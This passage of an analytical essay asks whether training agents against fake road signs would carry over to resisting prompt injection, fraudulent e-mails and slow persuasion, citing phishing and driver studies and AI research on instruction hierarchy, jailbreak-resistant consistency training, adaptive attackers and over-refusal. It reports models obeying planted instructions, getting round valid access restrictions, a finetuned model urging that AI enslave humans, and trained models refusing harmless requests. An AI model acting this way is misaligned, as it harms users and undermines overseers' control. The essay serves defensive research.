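| E-mail asking for payment into a new account | The supplier hasn't changed its account | In a phone call to the supplier |
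| Caller who claims to be from the IT department | No such person works there | In the staff list |
| Slow persuasion | The latest request goes far beyond what the agent first agreed to | In the record of the whole conversation |

An agent that had learned to compare signs with the street could tell that the placard was false, but it would have nothing similar to compare the e-mail with. It would need to know that it should phone the supplier.

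Some broader habits could still carry over. An agent could learn to demand more proof before doing anything harmful or irreversible, whether that is driving forward or making a bank transfer. It could also learn to stop and look for independent evidence when a message doesn't fit the situation. But it could instead learn from the same examples just never to drive towards people. It would then get every crossing right and be no better at handling e-mail, and you couldn't tell from its training scores which lesson it had learned.

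Slow persuasion is probably the hardest case. The caller who posed as a police officer only had to make each request slightly worse than the last. An agent that checks each message separately, as it would check each sign, might never find one odd enough to reject.

### What training does for people

UC San Diego Health has tested its staff's training against phishing, in which fraudsters send e-mails that trick people into clicking on a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses eight months of simulated phishing e-mails sent to 19,789 employees. Employees in a randomly chosen control group saw an error message if they clicked on the link. Those who clicked in the four other groups saw a page of training, which was either advice to read or an interactive exercise, and was either general or about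 the e-mail they had just fallen for.

The training helped only slightly. It reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 percent, and the average difference in failure rates was 1.7 percentage points. The content of the e-mail mattered far more, as these examples show:

| Subject of the fake e-mail | Untrained employees who clicked | Trained employees who clicked (average of four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
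| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

All of these e-mails arrived in the same inbox and called for the same skill, so any benefit was near transfer. Even that benefit was uneven. Trained employees clicked on the login message a third as often as untrained ones, but did no better on the similar password message. Few people fell for the password message, so that result may be due to chance. The vacation message is better evidence of this unevenness, because it went to nearly 18,000 people and about three in ten fell for it, whether or not they had been trained.

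People's lack of interest explains part of this. Employees in the trained groups saw the material only if they clicked on an e-mail. They ended more than half of the sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24 percent. Those who had finished an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of clicking on a later e-mail than those who had started one without finishing. The difference may be due to the exercise or to the kind of person who finishes exercises. A model in training can't close the page, so the small effect in people doesn't show that training would do as little for a machine.

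Some of the benefit may also have come from caution rather than better judgement. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Lain and others in which trained employees did no better than employees who had only received an e-mail warning them of the consequences of failing again. Such a warning doesn't teach anyone how to recognise a fake. Ho and colleagues measured only clicks on fake e-mails, so they would have counted an employee who had also stopped opening genuine links as a success.

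Research on psychological inoculation has the same problem. This method exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation so that they will recognise real manipulation. In *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (2019), Roozenbeek and van der Linden reported that people rated fake news as less reliable after playing a game in which they produced some. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with this game and a similar one. They found that players had become more inclined to call any news false, but no better at telling true news from false.

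### Training drivers for hacked cars

Training drivers has produced larger effects, but on tasks much closer to what they were trained on. In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, Parker, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put 32 people aged 18 to 26 in a simulator. Half had about ten minutes of training on how to respond if someone hacked their car. During later drives, the researchers played a siren, lit up warning signs on the dashboard, or took control of the car and moved it repeatedly between lanes.

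Trained drivers were much more likely to pull over in all three situations. That is a sensible response to a car that steers itself, and the training had included questions about this. What they had learned about sirens is less clear, because a driver should also make way for a real ambulance. Some participants pulled over, drove on when the siren stopped, and pulled over again when it restarted. The experiment included no genuine emergency, so the drivers may have learned to recognise a hacked car or just to stop whenever something odd happened.

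An experiment on a real road suggests that drivers also need to know what to do about their doubts. In *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, 50 people drove a medium-sized lorry while researchers tampered with its instrument panel. Drivers with no warning took an average of 30.3 seconds to react. Those who knew that an attack was possible took 16.1 seconds, and those who also had a simple procedure to follow took 7.5 seconds. Everyone in this last group stopped. AI agents may need a similar procedure, since some have noticed evidence against an instruction and followed it anyway. But the warned drivers had been told about the kind of attack they then faced, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the benefit would extend to other kinds.

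Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, comes closer to testing it. Drivers in a simulator received either training or a placebo programme and then faced three types of attack on an automated car. The trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily. Petkac suggests that the method might work in other domains, but the drivers faced only hacked cars, so the study didn't test whether the training would also protect them against something like a fraudulent e-mail.

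### Transfer in AI models

Language models have shown broader transfer than people have in these studies. The strongest evidence comes from *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to follow higher-ranked instructions when lower-ranked ones conflict with them. The tasks were very simple. The higher-ranked instruction might tell the model to include the word "kiwi" in its answer or never to reveal a PIN. A second AI model wrote messages to make the trained model disobey, and tried new approaches when those messages failed. A short program checked each answer, so the trained model couldn't earn a reward by merely sounding obedient.

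The trained model also did better on tasks unlike these. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, where planted instructions tried to make an agent do things like send malicious e-mails, the model's success rate rose from 44 to 100 percent. On another test, CyberSecEval 2, it rose only from 88 to 91 percent. When the developer supplied a safety policy, the share of unsafe answers fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. But the model got no better at resolving conflicts between two of the higher ranks, OpenAI's instructions and the developer's.

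Guo and colleagues usefully show that a rule about rank can spread to new subjects, since their model learned to protect a PIN and then refused to send a malicious e-mail. The subjects are quite different, but both tasks involve a low-ranked message that conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and the software labels both messages. A car's camera supplies no such labels, so a car would have to work out from the scene whether an instruction was valid, which the model didn't have to do.

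Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried a different approach in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They recorded how a model answered a plain question, then added something that shouldn't affect the answer and trained the model to answer as before. In one set of experiments, they added a user's mistaken opinion, because models tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. In the other, they added a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to help with something it would normally refuse. For example, a request for drug-making instructions might come with an order to play a boastful genius who never declines a challenge.

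Irpan and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks, which reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 67.8 to 2.9 percent on one test. Their tests included jailbreaks that the model hadn't seen in training. But they trained against sycophancy and jailbreaks separately, and they don't report whether a model that had learned to resist jailbreaks also stopped giving in to users' mistaken opinions, which would be the natural test of far transfer.

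Their method would also need changing for road signs. It works because a user's opinion should never affect the answer to a sum. If a developer trained a car to behave the same with a sign as without it, the car would ignore every stop sign as well as the "Proceed" placard. The training would have to include valid signs that should change what the car does.

Narrow training can affect a model's behavior well beyond the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This didn't happen with a model trained on the same code when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a lesson. The difference must have come from what the examples implied about why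 the code was written.

This makes far transfer from road signs more plausible, but the agent could still learn the wrong lesson. Examples of an agent disregarding official-looking orders could teach it to check whether orders are valid, or not to take orders very seriously. To encourage the first lesson, a developer could include the reason for each decision and plenty of signs that the agent should obey.

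Developers have begun to train for something like general judgement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company taught Astra "what common sense looks like in agentic environments", along with how to recognise prompt injection. OpenAI then tested it in situations that the training hadn't targeted. In one, an agent with a browsing task found a message board full of instructions to do improper things, such as disclose private information. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of trials, while Astra followed them in none.

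Another of these tests used valid restrictions, such as a message denying access to a file. Sol tried to get round them in 64 percent of trials and Astra in 19 percent. Astra was therefore less likely than Sol both to obey messages it should have ignored and to ignore messages it should have obeyed. General distrust could not have produced both. But OpenAI changed many parts of the training between the two models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the lessons in common sense caused the improvements. OpenAI also warns that models sometimes realise they are being tested.

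### Attackers who adapt

A model can do well on new examples and still fail against someone who studies its weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Once a defence is in place, an attacker can keep changing the attack until something works. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested.

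Guo and colleagues tested their own model in this way. They hired 127 people to attack it and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task, to be split among the successful attackers. The attackers could revise their messages as often as they liked, and they succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one, or 7.1 percent when a second copy of the trained model checked its answers. The training made attacks much harder, but the trained model still failed far more often than the 100 percent score on the fixed test would suggest.

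*GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains its models against an AI attacker that improves along with them. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, earns rewards for successful prompt injections, while the models it attacks earn rewards for resisting and finishing their original tasks. In one test, GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers. It also took over an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05 percent of its direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

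Outside testers have more success. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of indirect prompt injections and estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The figures below come from OpenAI, except those for Anthropic's Claude models, which come from The Decoder. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different versions of the benchmark, so small differences between their models mean little.

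| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Even a very low failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections, so about 0.21 percent succeeded. If every attempt had an independent chance of 0.21 percent, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have this chance of succeeding at least once:

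1 − (1 − 0.0021)^500 ≈ 0.65

Real attempts aren't independent, because most attackers learn from their failures and some tasks may be impossible to subvert. Cars running the same software may also all react to a road sign in the same way, so a sign that fools one could fool them all.

A single model's resistance can also vary between settings. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. Extra safeguards reduced the 78.6 percent only to 57.1 percent. If a model's resistance can change this much between two ways of using a computer,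 developers can't assume that resistance to misleading street signs will carry over to emails.

Newer models have narrowed this gap. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. These gains came from training and safeguards aimed at prompt injection itself, so they don't show that training on road signs could achieve the same.

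### Why signs are the easier problem

Authorities have standardised road signs, so a developer can give a car a nearly complete list of the valid ones and train it on each in rain, at dusk and behind a branch. No such list exists for valid e-mails. Unfamiliar wording is also weaker evidence of a fake than an unfamiliar shape is for a stop sign, because genuine letters from new customers normally contain it. Anthropic notes that an agent using a browser could encounter malicious instructions in any web page, embedded document, advertisement or script.

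A driver can also see most of what they need to judge a placard. An office agent often has to ask someone or open another system, and a careful fraudster will try to control that source too, for example by putting a false phone number in the e-mail. The agent may then follow its training exactly, call the number to check, and be told that the lie is true.

Training on absurd signs would teach an agent to look for contradictions, but a good manipulator leaves none. Unlike a sign, a person can answer the agent's questions, change their story to explain away each doubt, and send several harmless requests to build trust before sending a harmful one that looks like the rest. The vacation e-mail at UC San Diego Health worked without any of these tactics because it was plausible.

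Sign attackers can also adapt, as Burbano and colleagues did. Training on signs like theirs would be closer to the general problem than training on zombie warnings, but the attackers would still be limited to a few words and a few seconds.

Some attacks don't depend on the agent's judgement. *When Context Gets Root* shows how the software around a model can take text from a low-ranked source and later present it to the model with a higher rank, so that it looks like a genuine instruction from the developer. A driver who meets a hacked official sign is in a similar position, except that the driver can still look at the road.

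### The risk of blanket distrust

Developers need to check that training hasn't just taught an agent to refuse more requests. Guo and colleagues included in the training harmless requests they had rewritten to look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model resisted slightly more attacks, 95.7 percent instead of 94.1. But its score for accepting harmless requests fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent, and its helpfulness score on a separate safety test fell from 77.3 to 61.3 percent.

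Even with the harmless requests included, people liked the trained model's style somewhat less, and it did somewhat worse in a comparison of everyday answers. Irpan and colleagues used no such requests in their jailbreak training. Their most protective version let 5.7 percent of jailbreaks through but answered only 75.5 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful. A gentler version answered 88.3 percent of those requests but let 38.1 percent of jailbreaks through. They expect a better mix of training examples to reduce the unnecessary refusals.

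Small increases in distrust can do more harm than good because most messages are genuine. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is false. Training reduces the share of false messages that an agent obeys from 20 to 2 percent, but also reduces the share of genuine ones it obeys from 98 to 90 percent. Over 100,000 messages, the agent wrongly obeys 18 fewer and wrongly ignores 7,992 more. The training is worthwhile only if wrongly obeying a message is more than 444 times as bad as wrongly ignoring one. That could be true for bank transfers, but is very unlikely for diary appointments.

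An agent can reduce this problem by asking for confirmation instead of refusing. Too many questions would cause delays, as they did for Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut, and people who receive hundreds of them may start approving everything.

### A decisive experiment

To test the fourth premise, researchers could train several copies of one vision-language model, each in a different way. One copy would learn from matched pairs of road scenes. In half of the pairs, only the scene would change, so that obeying "Proceed" was right when a road worker stood by an empty crossing and wrong when people were on the crossing. In the other half, only the sign would change. The model then couldn't succeed by memorising bad signs or by always stopping near people.

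A second copy would train on the same number of pairs, but these would be text only and taken from work documents. For example, one note in a shared calendar might validly move a meeting, while another might falsely tell the agent to delete the calendar. A third copy would learn a simple rule to refuse any instruction it finds in its surroundings. The last copy would get no extra training. The trained copies would need the same amount of computing and equally detailed feedback. Otherwise, the effect of more training or more detailed feedback could be mistaken for the effect of the training material.

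All four copies would then face new road signs, web pages, e-mails and people who falsely claimed authority. In a longer test, someone would build trust over 30 or 40 messages before making a harmful request. None of these kinds of message would have appeared in the work documents, so the text-trained copy wouldn't have an unfair advantage. Every test would contain equal numbers of valid and invalid instructions, written to look equally plausible. People would judge the instructions beforehand to check that the answers were clear.

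The researchers would report separately how often each model wrongly obeyed messages and how often it wrongly ignored them. If an untrained model wrongly obeyed 10 percent of false e-mails, they would need to test each model on about 430 false e-mails to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 5 percent at the usual significance level. They should also repeat the training several times, because two runs of the same training can give different results. Attackers with equal time and money would then try to break each version, starting from messages that had failed.

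| Result for the sign-trained model | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| It improves on new signs and nothing else | The training is useful for cars, but the fourth premise is false |
| It obeys fewer false e-mails but also ignores more valid ones, like the refusal model | It learned caution, and the refusal rule is a cheaper way to get that |
| It makes fewer errors of both kinds on web pages, e-mails and false authority | It learned some general judgement, and the fourth premise is at least partly true |
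| It does this, but the text-trained model does it better | Skill with signs carries over, but developers should train on text if they want to protect office agents |
| It improves on fixed tests but attackers break it as easily as the untrained model | It learned to recognise familiar tricks and would give little protection against a determined opponent |

Training on signs would most likely make a model clearly better at resisting signs and slightly better at resisting other manipulation, mainly single messages that ask for something obviously dangerous. Training models to rank instructions has generalized more widely, but in that case the software labeled each message with its source. The strongest evidence for the fourth premise would be the sign-trained model also withstanding the 40-message conversation, because none of the signs in its training would have involved an attempt to win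 its trust.
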